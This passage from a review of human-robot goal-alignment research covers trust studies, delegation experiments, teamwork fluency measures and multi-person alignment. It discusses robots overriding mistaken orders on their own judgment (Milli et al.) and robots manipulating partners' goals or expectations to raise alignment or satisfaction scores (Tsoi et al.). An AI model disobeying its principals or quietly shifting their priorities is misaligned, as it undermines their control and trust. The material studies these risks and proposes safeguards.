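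A stronger comparison would be with a fixed robot that has sensible weights, like the non-learner in the informed-prior experiment. Students' trust in that robot averaged 0.73, and they agreed with it at 36.0 sites. For the adaptive robot that started with the uninformed prior, the figures were 0.65 and 35.6. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different students, but a good guess about the average student seems to have worked at least as well as learning about each student from scratch.

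The uninformed-prior experiment therefore shows that adapting can make up for a bad starting point, but not that personalised weights are better than well-chosen general ones. Personalisation should matter more when people differ widely. If half of a group have a health weight of 0.3 and the other half 0.8, a robot set to the average of 0.55 fits nobody well. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were quite similar and expect an accurate prior to be harder to build for a more varied population.

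The design may also have exaggerated the difference in trust. Each student used all three robots, so the adaptive one could have seemed better by contrast with two unhelpful advisers. Bhat and colleagues chose this design because trust varies so much from person to person that separate groups would be hard to compare. They did vary the order of the robots, and they could check for a contrast effect by comparing only each student's first mission, although that would leave about eight students per robot.

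Bhat and colleagues also cite a driving study by Natarajan and colleagues, in which people trusted automated vehicles more when the vehicles continuously adapted their driving style to users' changing preferences.

### Why didn't the missions go better?

The adaptive robot's average performance score did not differ significantly from the non-learner's with either prior. It was 5.7 points higher with the uninformed prior and 5.6 points lower with the informed prior. The score used each student's own weights, so it should have favoured a robot that adapted to the student's goals.

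A sample of 24 students could easily miss a worthwhile improvement. For example, if students' scores with the two robots had a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.7-point difference would run from about −2 to 13. The true effect could be zero or large enough to matter on a real mission.

Bhat and colleagues suggest that performance was similar because students mostly decided for themselves, which the researchers had made easier by redesigning the screen after an earlier experiment. If so, the adaptive robot mainly learned to recommend what students were going to do anyway, and such recommendations cannot affect the score.

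Such a robot may still be useful. Repeatedly overruling an adviser's wrong recommendations is tiring, which could explain the lower frustration and workload. But students' belief that they performed better with the adaptive robot is not good evidence that they did.

To test whether alignment improves performance, researchers could show the drone's scan only to the robot. A soldier with a health weight of 0.8 would then depend on the robot to know which buildings were dangerous. A robot with a health weight of 0.5 could do real harm if the soldier followed its advice, while a well-matched robot could prevent injuries the soldier would not have foreseen.

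### Choosing whether to delegate

*Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators* (Lee, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had more reason to use advice. Each of the 132 participants played a doctor who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had a score from 1 to 5 for profit, relationship with the clinic, and severity of their condition.

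Lee gave participants the goals of getting the highest total and making the relationship points exceed the profit points by at least 10. Each point short of that target reduced the final score by 10%. For example, a selection worth 150 points with a difference of 9 scored 135.

After choosing their patients, participants saw the totals that a collaborator had supposedly achieved with the same list. They could keep their own selection or replace it with the collaborator's. Lee described the collaborator as either a person or an automated system, but all the recommendations were prepared in advance. The goal-aligned collaborators met the 10-point target. The misaligned ones had the same total before the penalty but favoured the wrong kind of points and missed the target.

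| | Aligned collaborator | Misaligned collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 66 | 66 |
| Accepted the collaborator's selection | 39 | 0 |
| Finished with the best possible selection | 44 | 8 |

Of the 39 people who delegated, 24 thought their collaborator was human and 15 thought it was automated. Across the whole experiment, the difference between human and automated collaborators was not significant.

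The misaligned collaborators' selections broke the scoring rule, so anyone who wanted a good score had a reason to reject them. This explains the result more simply than a dislike of partners with different goals. Lee could have separated the two explanations by offering some participants a collaborator with different priorities whose selection scored just as well.

The improvement in performance has the same problem, because the aligned collaborator always offered the best possible selection. Ten of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator had already found that selection themselves, and another 34 reached it by accepting the recommendation. This shows that people can do much better by delegating to a partner who knows something they don't, but not how much the shared goal contributed beyond the quality of the advice.

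Forty-two participants followed their own goals instead of those Lee gave them, and 38 of the 42 put the sickest patients first. Several saw this as a moral duty in any healthcare setting. They lost about 7 points on average, out of a possible 153, by prioritising severity. For these people, the "aligned" collaborator matched the experimenter's instructions but not what they wanted, which may be one reason why 27 of the 66 people with an aligned collaborator kept their own selection.

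Delegation also depended on things unrelated to goals. Some participants accepted a human collaborator's selection to spare the person's feelings or help their career. Participants often expected to be able to discuss the decision with a human collaborator, but rarely with an automated one.

### Trust and responsiveness

Lee's participants made a single decision about a collaborator they had just met. Over a longer task, people can also see how a partner responds to them. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes Erin Chiou and John Lee's account, in which trust grows out of repeated interactions and their outcomes. They emphasise responsivity, or how effectively an automated system adapts to the person and the situation. A reliable system could still be unresponsive if it gave everyone the same advice whatever they needed.

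Chiou and John Lee also distinguish coordination, in which partners arrange the timing of their actions, from cooperation, in which they negotiate differing goals. Trust often grows after a "strain test", in which one partner helps the other against its own interests. For example, a robot might have the goal of saving the vehicle's battery but send the vehicle anyway because the soldier is worried. The soldier then learns that the robot will put its own priority aside. If the robot had exactly the same goals as the soldier, it would never have to make such a sacrifice, and the soldier could not learn this about it.

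This account suggests two reasons why students might have trusted the adaptive robot. Its advice matched their goals more closely, and they might have noticed it responding to their choices. The experiments support the first reason more strongly. The adaptive robot responded to students in both experiments, but it gained no extra trust when the other robots were already well matched. Responding to students did not seem to increase trust by itself, although the changes may have been too small to notice when the robot began with a good estimate.

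Researchers could test whether visible responsiveness affects trust by comparing two robots that give identical advice. One would announce its adjustments, for example by saying, "You chose the vehicle last time, so I'll be more careful," while the other would not mention them. Any difference in trust would come from the announcements, because both robots' goals would match the person's equally well.

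Such an experiment would need a way to measure responsivity. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee propose five working criteria. The system should have the resources for its job, anticipate the person's needs, make the division of work clear, understand the context, and prioritize shared goals. They had not yet tested these criteria in an experiment with people when they proposed them. Under the last criterion, a responsive system may sometimes have to put the team's goals ahead of its partner's, so responsivity differs from copying the partner's goal weights.

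A robot can also seem to understand human values without gaining much influence. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 people labelled sets of pictures alongside two robot heads. Between rounds, the robots described other pictures. One related them to human experience, saying, for example, how wonderful it is to have someone to take care of you, while the other commented on visual details, such as pastel colours.

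In an experiment by Pusceddu and colleagues, participants could tell which robot was "value-aware". They looked at it more and rated it as more loyal, but their choices showed no clear preference for its opinions. When both robots disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in about one in four trials. The experiment varied how the robots talked about values, not what they were trying to achieve, so it provides little evidence about goal alignment. In the Scout Exploration Game, trust did not differ between groups, even though the closeness of the goals did.

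### Measuring smooth teamwork

Researchers often measure fluency with a few simple quantities:

- **Human idle time** is how long the person spends waiting.
- **Robot idle time** is how long the robot spends waiting.
- **Concurrent activity** is how long both are working at once.
- **Functional delay** is the time between one partner finishing a step and the other starting the step that follows from it.

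Researchers can report each of these in seconds or as a share of the whole task.

For example, a person and a robot cook together for 60 seconds. The person chops onions for the first 20 seconds, waits for 10, then washes plates until the end. The robot waits for the onions, starts cooking them at 25 seconds and finishes at 50.

| Measure | Time | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human idle time | 10 seconds | 17% |
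| Robot idle time | 35 seconds | 58% |
| Concurrent activity | 20 seconds | 33% |
| Functional delay | 5 seconds | 8% |

The robot's long wait at the start may be unavoidable because it has nothing to cook. The functional delay is more informative because the onions were ready for five seconds before the robot used them.

None of these measures depends on whether the work is useful. Suppose the person wants to serve soup as quickly as possible, but the robot prioritizes a clean kitchen and scrubs the counters throughout. The robot has no idle time and concurrent activity is high, yet the person gets little help with the soup. Two cooks with identical goals, meanwhile, may both be idle while they wait for a pot to boil. Fluency measures therefore cannot replace measures of goal alignment.

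### Matching how people work

Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022), in *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, tested whether an artificial partner works more smoothly when it adapts to a person's way of working. Their 125 participants played the cooking game Overcooked in five kitchens, with one adaptive and one non-adaptive software agent. In every 60-second round, the goal was to serve as many onion soups as possible.

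To build the adaptive agent, the researchers grouped recordings of human pairs by strategy and trained a separate set of behaviours for each. In some pairs, for example, each cook took charge of particular jobs, while in others both did whatever was needed next. During a game, the agent compared the person's actions with those expected under each strategy, giving more weight to recent actions, and blended the behaviours based on how closely each strategy matched. The other agent had trained with a single model of human play that combined all the strategies.

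| Measure | Result with the adaptive agent |
|---|---|
| Soups served | More in 2 of 5 kitchens |
| Concurrent activity | Higher in 4 of 5 |
| Agent's idle time | Lower in all 5 |
| Human idle time | Lower overall |
| Participants' ratings of fluency | Higher in 3 of 5 |

Zhao and colleagues had also planned to look at functional delay, but their results cover only idle time and concurrent activity.

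Smoother timing did not always improve performance or make participants prefer the agent. In the kitchen called Coordination Ring, the adaptive agent spent less time idle, but teams did not serve more soups and participants preferred the other agent. Participants clearly preferred the adaptive agent in only one kitchen, Forced Coordination, where it also helped teams serve more soups.

The experiment varied ways of working, not goals. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to give each strategy its own weights for steps such as picking up a dish or placing an onion in a pot, but these weights describe different ways of reaching the same result. A pair that prepares plates early and a pair that waits until the soup is ready both want to serve as many soups as they can.

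Matching a partner's strategy isn't always best. When Zhao and colleagues paired their strategy-specific agents with each other in simulation, some pairs with matching strategies did worse than pairs with different ones. If both cooks concentrate on onions, for example, nobody fetches the plates. A robot may serve a shared goal better by complementing what the person does.

### A high score without much cooperation

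The number of soups served also does not always show how a team worked. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two kitchens. In one, a wall separates the cooks and they have to pass each other ingredients. In the other, either cook can make soup alone while the partner does nothing useful.

Biswas and colleagues measure cooperation by what they call constructive interdependence. They describe every action by what must be true before it and what becomes true after it. Two cooks' actions are interdependent if one makes the other possible. For example, if the person puts an onion on the counter, the agent can pick it up.

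The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions. The object must contribute to the final goal, so the onion has to end up in a soup. The object must also not return to where it started. If the agent picks up the onion and then puts it back for the person to collect, the exchange does not count because it achieves nothing.

The researchers tested four existing software agents with 36 students. The team's score and the number of constructive interdependencies correlated at 0.81 in the kitchen where cooks had to cooperate, but at only 0.19 in the one where cooperation was optional. Squaring these correlations shows that cooperation goes along with about 66% of the variation in scores in the first kitchen and 4% in the second.

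In a kitchen where cooperation was optional, teams of people and an agent called COLE scored 76 on average, with only 1.9 constructive interdependencies. In a kitchen where cooperation was required, they scored 57, with 11.4. The kitchens have different layouts, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the higher score plainly didn't come from more cooperation.

The agents also often failed to respond when people seemed to offer help. In the optional kitchen, they left between 70% and 98% of the students' attempts to start an exchange unanswered, compared with 37% to 41% in the other kitchen. Some of these attempts may not have been real offers, because the method counts an onion on the counter as a possible start to an exchange, even though the person may have put it there to free their hands.

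Both partners in each of these teams received the same reward for every soup, so they had a common goal by design. Sharing a goal was not enough to make the agents cooperate. A high score can come from one capable partner, or from a person who has learned to work around an unhelpful partner.

But less cooperation isn't necessarily a fault. If two cooks can each make soup efficiently at their own end of the kitchen, passing onions to each other may only slow them down. In preliminary tests, Biswas and colleagues rewarded agents for constructive interdependence during training, and the agents cooperated more but scored about the same. The measure also leaves out forms of cooperation that don't involve passing objects, such as moving out of someone's way.

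*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied 241 people who each played four games of the card game Hanabi with one program and four with another. The final score only weakly predicted how people felt about a program as a teammate. Better predictors included how varied its actions were, how well it played with other programs, and how often it made moves that were obviously good or bad given the information available. A player who wants to win may therefore still dislike a successful partner if its moves seem senseless.

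### Does goal alignment itself make teamwork smoother?

These experiments provide almost no direct evidence that closer alignment makes teamwork smoother. Zhao and colleagues measured timing but kept the goal the same. So did Roessling and colleagues, whose agent worked much better with people once it slowed to a human pace. Biswas and colleagues measured cooperation among partners with a common reward. In the uninformed-prior experiment, the robots differed in how well their goals matched the students', but they only gave advice between buildings, so there was little joint action to time. The students' reports of lower workload and frustration are encouraging, but they don't measure how smoothly the teams worked.

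Mismatched goals could disrupt a team's timing. A person who wants to serve soup quickly may start a second pot before the first is finished. A robot that prioritizes avoiding waste might hold back the onions until someone orders another soup, and the person would have to wait. But if the two worked on separate dishes, their different priorities might not affect the timing.

A direct test could use those two goals, speed and avoiding waste. Researchers would first estimate how each person weights them, then pair that person with a robot that has similar weights in one round and a robot that has very different weights in another. Both robots would need the same speed and skills, and both would need to signal their next step so that neither was easier to predict. The kitchen task should require handovers, since the partners could otherwise avoid the conflict by working apart. The researchers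 should measure idle time, functional delay and how much of the robot's work the person undoes or ignores, because a robot with the wrong goals can still have little idle time.

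## Should a robot always adopt its partner's goals?

Adopting the partner's goals is a good default for a robot that helps one person with a task that mainly affects that person. It works less well when the robot has misunderstood what the person cares about, when the person's priorities harm the mission, or when the result affects other people. A robot can also make the goals match by changing the person's goals instead of its own, which would count as a success under most alignment scores.

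### The case for full adoption

In the search task, the soldier is the one who gets shot if the robot's advice is bad, so the soldier has a strong claim to decide how much risk is worth taking. The robot's own weights may be just a designer's default setting. Bhat and colleagues also argue in their companion paper that value alignment helps make machine partners morally acceptable.

Trust is also a practical reason for a robot to adapt to its partner's goals, because people ignore advisers they don't trust. Students trusted the adaptive robot more than the poorly matched ones and were more willing to rely on it. Bhat and colleagues consider these benefits key to whether people will accept robots in their homes and workplaces.

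### Following orders or following goals

People sometimes make choices that don't serve their own goals. Suppose a tired soldier with a health weight of 0.8 decides to walk into a building with a 60% chance of a threat. If both penalties are 10, the expected loss is 4.8 for walking in, compared with 2 for using the vehicle.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare two ways of responding to such mistakes. In their model, a person gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. As in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, only the person knows the reward that both partners receive. The person sometimes gives a poor order. One robot follows every order. The other uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's weights, then takes the best action under that estimate. The benefit of the second approach is:

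autonomy advantage = expected reward from the robot's action − expected reward from the person's order

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well in expectation by acting on its average estimate of the weights as by obeying. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The worse the person's orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain by departing from them, although it learns more slowly because the orders are less reliable evidence.

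This result supports adopting a person's goals, as long as the robot doesn't also copy every choice the person makes. In the search task, a robot adviser can pursue the tired soldier's goals by recommending the vehicle, which lets the soldier reconsider without being overruled.

In simulations, a robot whose list of goals left out some of the features the person cared about could do worse than a blindly obedient one. It also disobeyed too often, because it mistook sensible orders for errors. Including irrelevant features did much less harm. This made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still outperformed the blindly obedient one.

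For example, a soldier orders the vehicle to a building that everyone knows is empty. No balance between health and time justifies the 15-second delay, so a robot that accounts for only those two goals would treat the order as a mistake. But the soldier may want the vehicle to carry out a wounded civilian.

Milli and colleagues use such orders as a warning sign. Their robot always obeys the first ten orders. It also finds the weights that best explain each order on its own and checks whether they would lead to the same action, as they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot is probably missing a goal, so it continues to obey. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

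The simulated people made random mistakes, but an exhausted or frightened person may repeat the same mistake, which a robot could easily take for a preference. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They don't mean that robots should obey everyone, since a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

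### When the person's weights don't suit the mission

A soldier can make the best choices by their own standard and still harm the mission. A soldier with a health weight of 0.9 wants the vehicle whenever the chance of a threat is above 11%. Using it at all 40 sites would take 10 of the 25 minutes.

Bhat and colleagues suggest looking for a middle ground between full alignment and none, especially when the person is extremely risk-averse. They don't specify how to find it and have not tested the idea with people. The simplest version would be a weighted average:

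robot's weight = λ × person's weight + (1 − λ) × mission's weight

Here λ is the person's share of the blend. Suppose a commanding officer sets the mission's health weight at 0.6. The table shows what the robot would recommend at four buildings with threat levels of 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%.

| Soldier's share (λ) | Robot's health weight | Threshold for the vehicle | Recommends the vehicle at |
|---|---|---|---|
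| 100% | 0.90 | 11% | 20%, 30%, 50%, 80% |
| 75% | 0.83 | 21% | 30%, 50%, 80% |
| 50% | 0.75 | 33% | 50%, 80% |
| 25% | 0.68 | 48% | 50%, 80% |
| 0% | 0.60 | 67% | 80% |

Lowering the share from 100% to 75% changes the advice at one of these four buildings, but lowering it from 50% to 25% does not change the advice at any of them. The effect of a blend therefore depends on which buildings the team encounters.

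A robot that blends the two sets of weights equally chooses the action with the lower average loss. At the 30% building, going in unprotected has a loss 1.7 higher than using the vehicle under the soldier's weights but 2.2 lower under the mission's, so the robot chooses going in unprotected. At the 50% building, using the vehicle has a loss 3.5 lower under the soldier's weights and only 1 higher under the mission's, so the robot chooses the vehicle.

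Blending the weights is a reasonable compromise if the soldier knows about it. Otherwise, the soldier gets advice that is wrong by their own standard and can't tell. A robot that fully adopted the soldier's goals could instead state the conflict: "By your priorities, you should use the vehicle, but then we probably won't reach the last six buildings." The soldier can then weigh the mission's needs and still make the decision. This is probably better when there is time to talk and the soldier cares about the mission. It won't help if the soldier doesn't mind leaving buildings unsearched.

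### Guiding a willing partner

A robot can also try to lead its partner to a better strategy. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) studies a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forward. A partner who doesn't know this may want to turn the table the other way.

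The robot estimates the person's adaptability, which is the probability that they will switch to the robot's strategy after a disagreement. It starts with five equally likely values between 0 and 1, so its average estimate is 50%. If the person has a chance to switch and doesn't, the estimate falls to 25%, and after a second refusal to about 17%. The robot begins by turning the table its own way. It keeps trying if the person seems likely to switch, and otherwise adopts their strategy.

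Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people who initially preferred the worse strategy. They clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. Of those who worked with the mutually adaptive robot, 57% ended up using the better strategy, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference by swapping roles with them. A third robot never gave way, so everyone who worked with it had to switch to the better strategy to finish the task. Participants rated it less trustworthy than the mutually adaptive robot, which they trusted about as much as the one that learned their preference.

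*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment in which 51 people used a joystick to guide a robot arm towards one of two bottles. After each person chose a bottle, the researchers made the other one the better goal. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for reaching the preferred one, and lost up to 0.32 points for each step it took against the person's apparent goal. Ignoring discounting, the robot could lose up to 1.28 points over four such steps, more than the 1 extra point for reaching the better bottle.

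| | Robot always went to the better bottle | Mutually adaptive robot | Robot followed the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Always reached the better bottle | 9 of 16 people chose the better bottle in the last trial | 2 of 17 people changed goals at any point |
| Trust | Lowest | High | Not significantly different from the adaptive robot |

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises experiments in manipulation, social navigation and shared control. In all three settings, teams performed better when the person and robot adapted to each other than when only the robot adapted, and trust was similar.

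These results are good evidence about disagreements over how to do a job, but weaker evidence about conflicting goal weights. Someone who turns a table the wrong way may not know about the sensor, whereas a soldier knows how much they want to avoid being shot. The method also requires the robot to know which strategy is better, which the researchers ensured in these experiments. A robot that was wrong would lead its most cooperative partners to the worse strategy.

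Giving way also has drawbacks. In a follow-up with 43 people, those who had refused to switch trusted the robot more afterwards, but only 13% of them switched when they repeated the task. In another follow-up, participants carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Some refused to step aside because the robot had given way before and they expected it to again. A robot that said "I can't see the door from this side" might have persuaded more people without a standoff, and they would have known why they were changing.

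### When several people have a claim

The advice to adopt a partner's goals is incomplete when more than one person could be the partner. Bhat and colleagues mention a rehabilitation robot that sets a patient's exercises and must balance pain tolerance against long-term health. Suppose a woman buys such a robot for her father. She weights his recovery at 0.8 and his comfort at 0.2, while he weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. If a robot's alignment with a person is 1 minus the gap between their recovery weights, three possible robots score as follows.

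| Robot's recovery weight | Alignment with the daughter | Alignment with the father | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The average score is the same for any robot whose weight falls between the daughter's and her father's, so it cannot show whether the robot serves the daughter who bought it, the father who is the patient, or neither. Reporting only the daughter's score would make a robot that matched her weight look perfect, even if it pushed her father through exercises he found unbearable.

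In a larger team, an average alignment score can favour the majority. If two soldiers have a health weight of 0.8 and a third has 0.3, a robot that copies the first two gets an average alignment of 0.83, while one that uses the mean of all three weights gets 0.78. Researchers should therefore report a separate score for each person and say who was left out.

McKinlay and colleagues found that most of the research they reviewed considers alignment between only two agents. They note that satisfying everyone fully is often impossible, and that different ways of combining people's values may benefit different people. They also warn that the values of designers and owners may be overrepresented compared with those of less powerful users, so they want the method of combining values to be transparent.

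A robot can still fully adopt its partners' goals if different people have authority over different decisions. When a robot helps a father with physiotherapy, for example, he could decide how much pain to accept, his physiotherapist could rule out dangerous exercises, and his daughter could decide how much to spend. The robot would then adopt the goals of whoever has the right to make each decision. This doesn't settle every case, because two soldiers who have to enter the same building together can't both get their way if they disagree.

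### Raising alignment by changing the person

A robot's behaviour inevitably affects its partner. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose that robots should model this influence and use it deliberately. Their robot keeps track of both the physical task and the person's internal state, such as trust, expectations and comfort. It can't observe that state directly, so it estimates it from cues such as speech, posture and facial expressions. Its reward has two parts:

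reward = (task progress, human satisfaction)

Task progress depends on the physical situation and the robot's action. Satisfaction also depends on the person's internal state, which the robot's actions can change. The best action for one may not be best for the other, so the two remain separate and the designer has to decide how to balance them. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to regain someone's trust.

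A robot rewarded partly for its partner's satisfaction could earn more reward by making pessimistic promises. Tsoi and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people judge outcomes relative to their expectations, and they suggest that a robot might sometimes aim to exceed low expectations. Suppose one robot promises to finish in 10 minutes and takes 12, while another promises 20 and takes 15. The second is slower but may leave the person happier.

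A robot that can influence someone's mental state for good can use the same means to manipulate them, a general problem that Tsoi and colleagues call "influential inseparability". They argue that ignoring this influence would be worse, because designers can't limit something they haven't modelled. They suggest two safeguards, both still proposals: limiting how quickly a robot may change a person's trust, and adding terms to its objective that protect the person's autonomy.

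So far, the evidence for the framework is modest. In a small case study, students followed instructions to steer a Boston Dynamics Spot robot either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the robot's competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements can change what people think of its abilities, but not that they can change people's goals.

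### Telling learning from persuasion

Suppose a soldier begins with a health weight of 0.8 and a robot with 0.5. Two very different missions could produce the same alignment score.

| | Soldier's weight | Robot's weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot learns | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.3 → 0 |
| The robot persuades | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0 |

A score that only compares the partners' goals does not show which partner changed theirs. In the joystick experiment, for example, measuring only whether the person and the robot ended up heading for the same bottle would not show whether the robot had followed the person or the person had given in. Of the participants who changed their preference while working with the mutually adaptive robot, all but one gave reasons connected to the robot's behaviour.

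To distinguish learning from persuasion, researchers need to record each partner's weights separately throughout the task, along with what the robot said and did before the person's weights changed. A soldier's weight might move from 0.8 to 0.5 because the robot correctly reported that civilians were dying during the delays, or because it exaggerated the number of deaths. The weights would be the same in both cases. Researchers could check the robot's statements against the facts, then show the soldier the record and ask whether they still stand by their new priorities.

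People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the robot, so researchers would need a comparison group whose robot gives no advice. Designers could reduce the robot's incentive to persuade by scoring it against the person's initial goals and updating those goals only when the person confirms a change. The robot would then gain nothing by quietly shifting someone's priorities, but it might be slow to respond when those priorities really did change.

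Bhat and colleagues already have some of the data for a first test. Students set the slider between health and time before each of their three missions. Comparing the settings before and after each of the first two missions could show whether students' priorities moved towards those of the robot they had just worked with.
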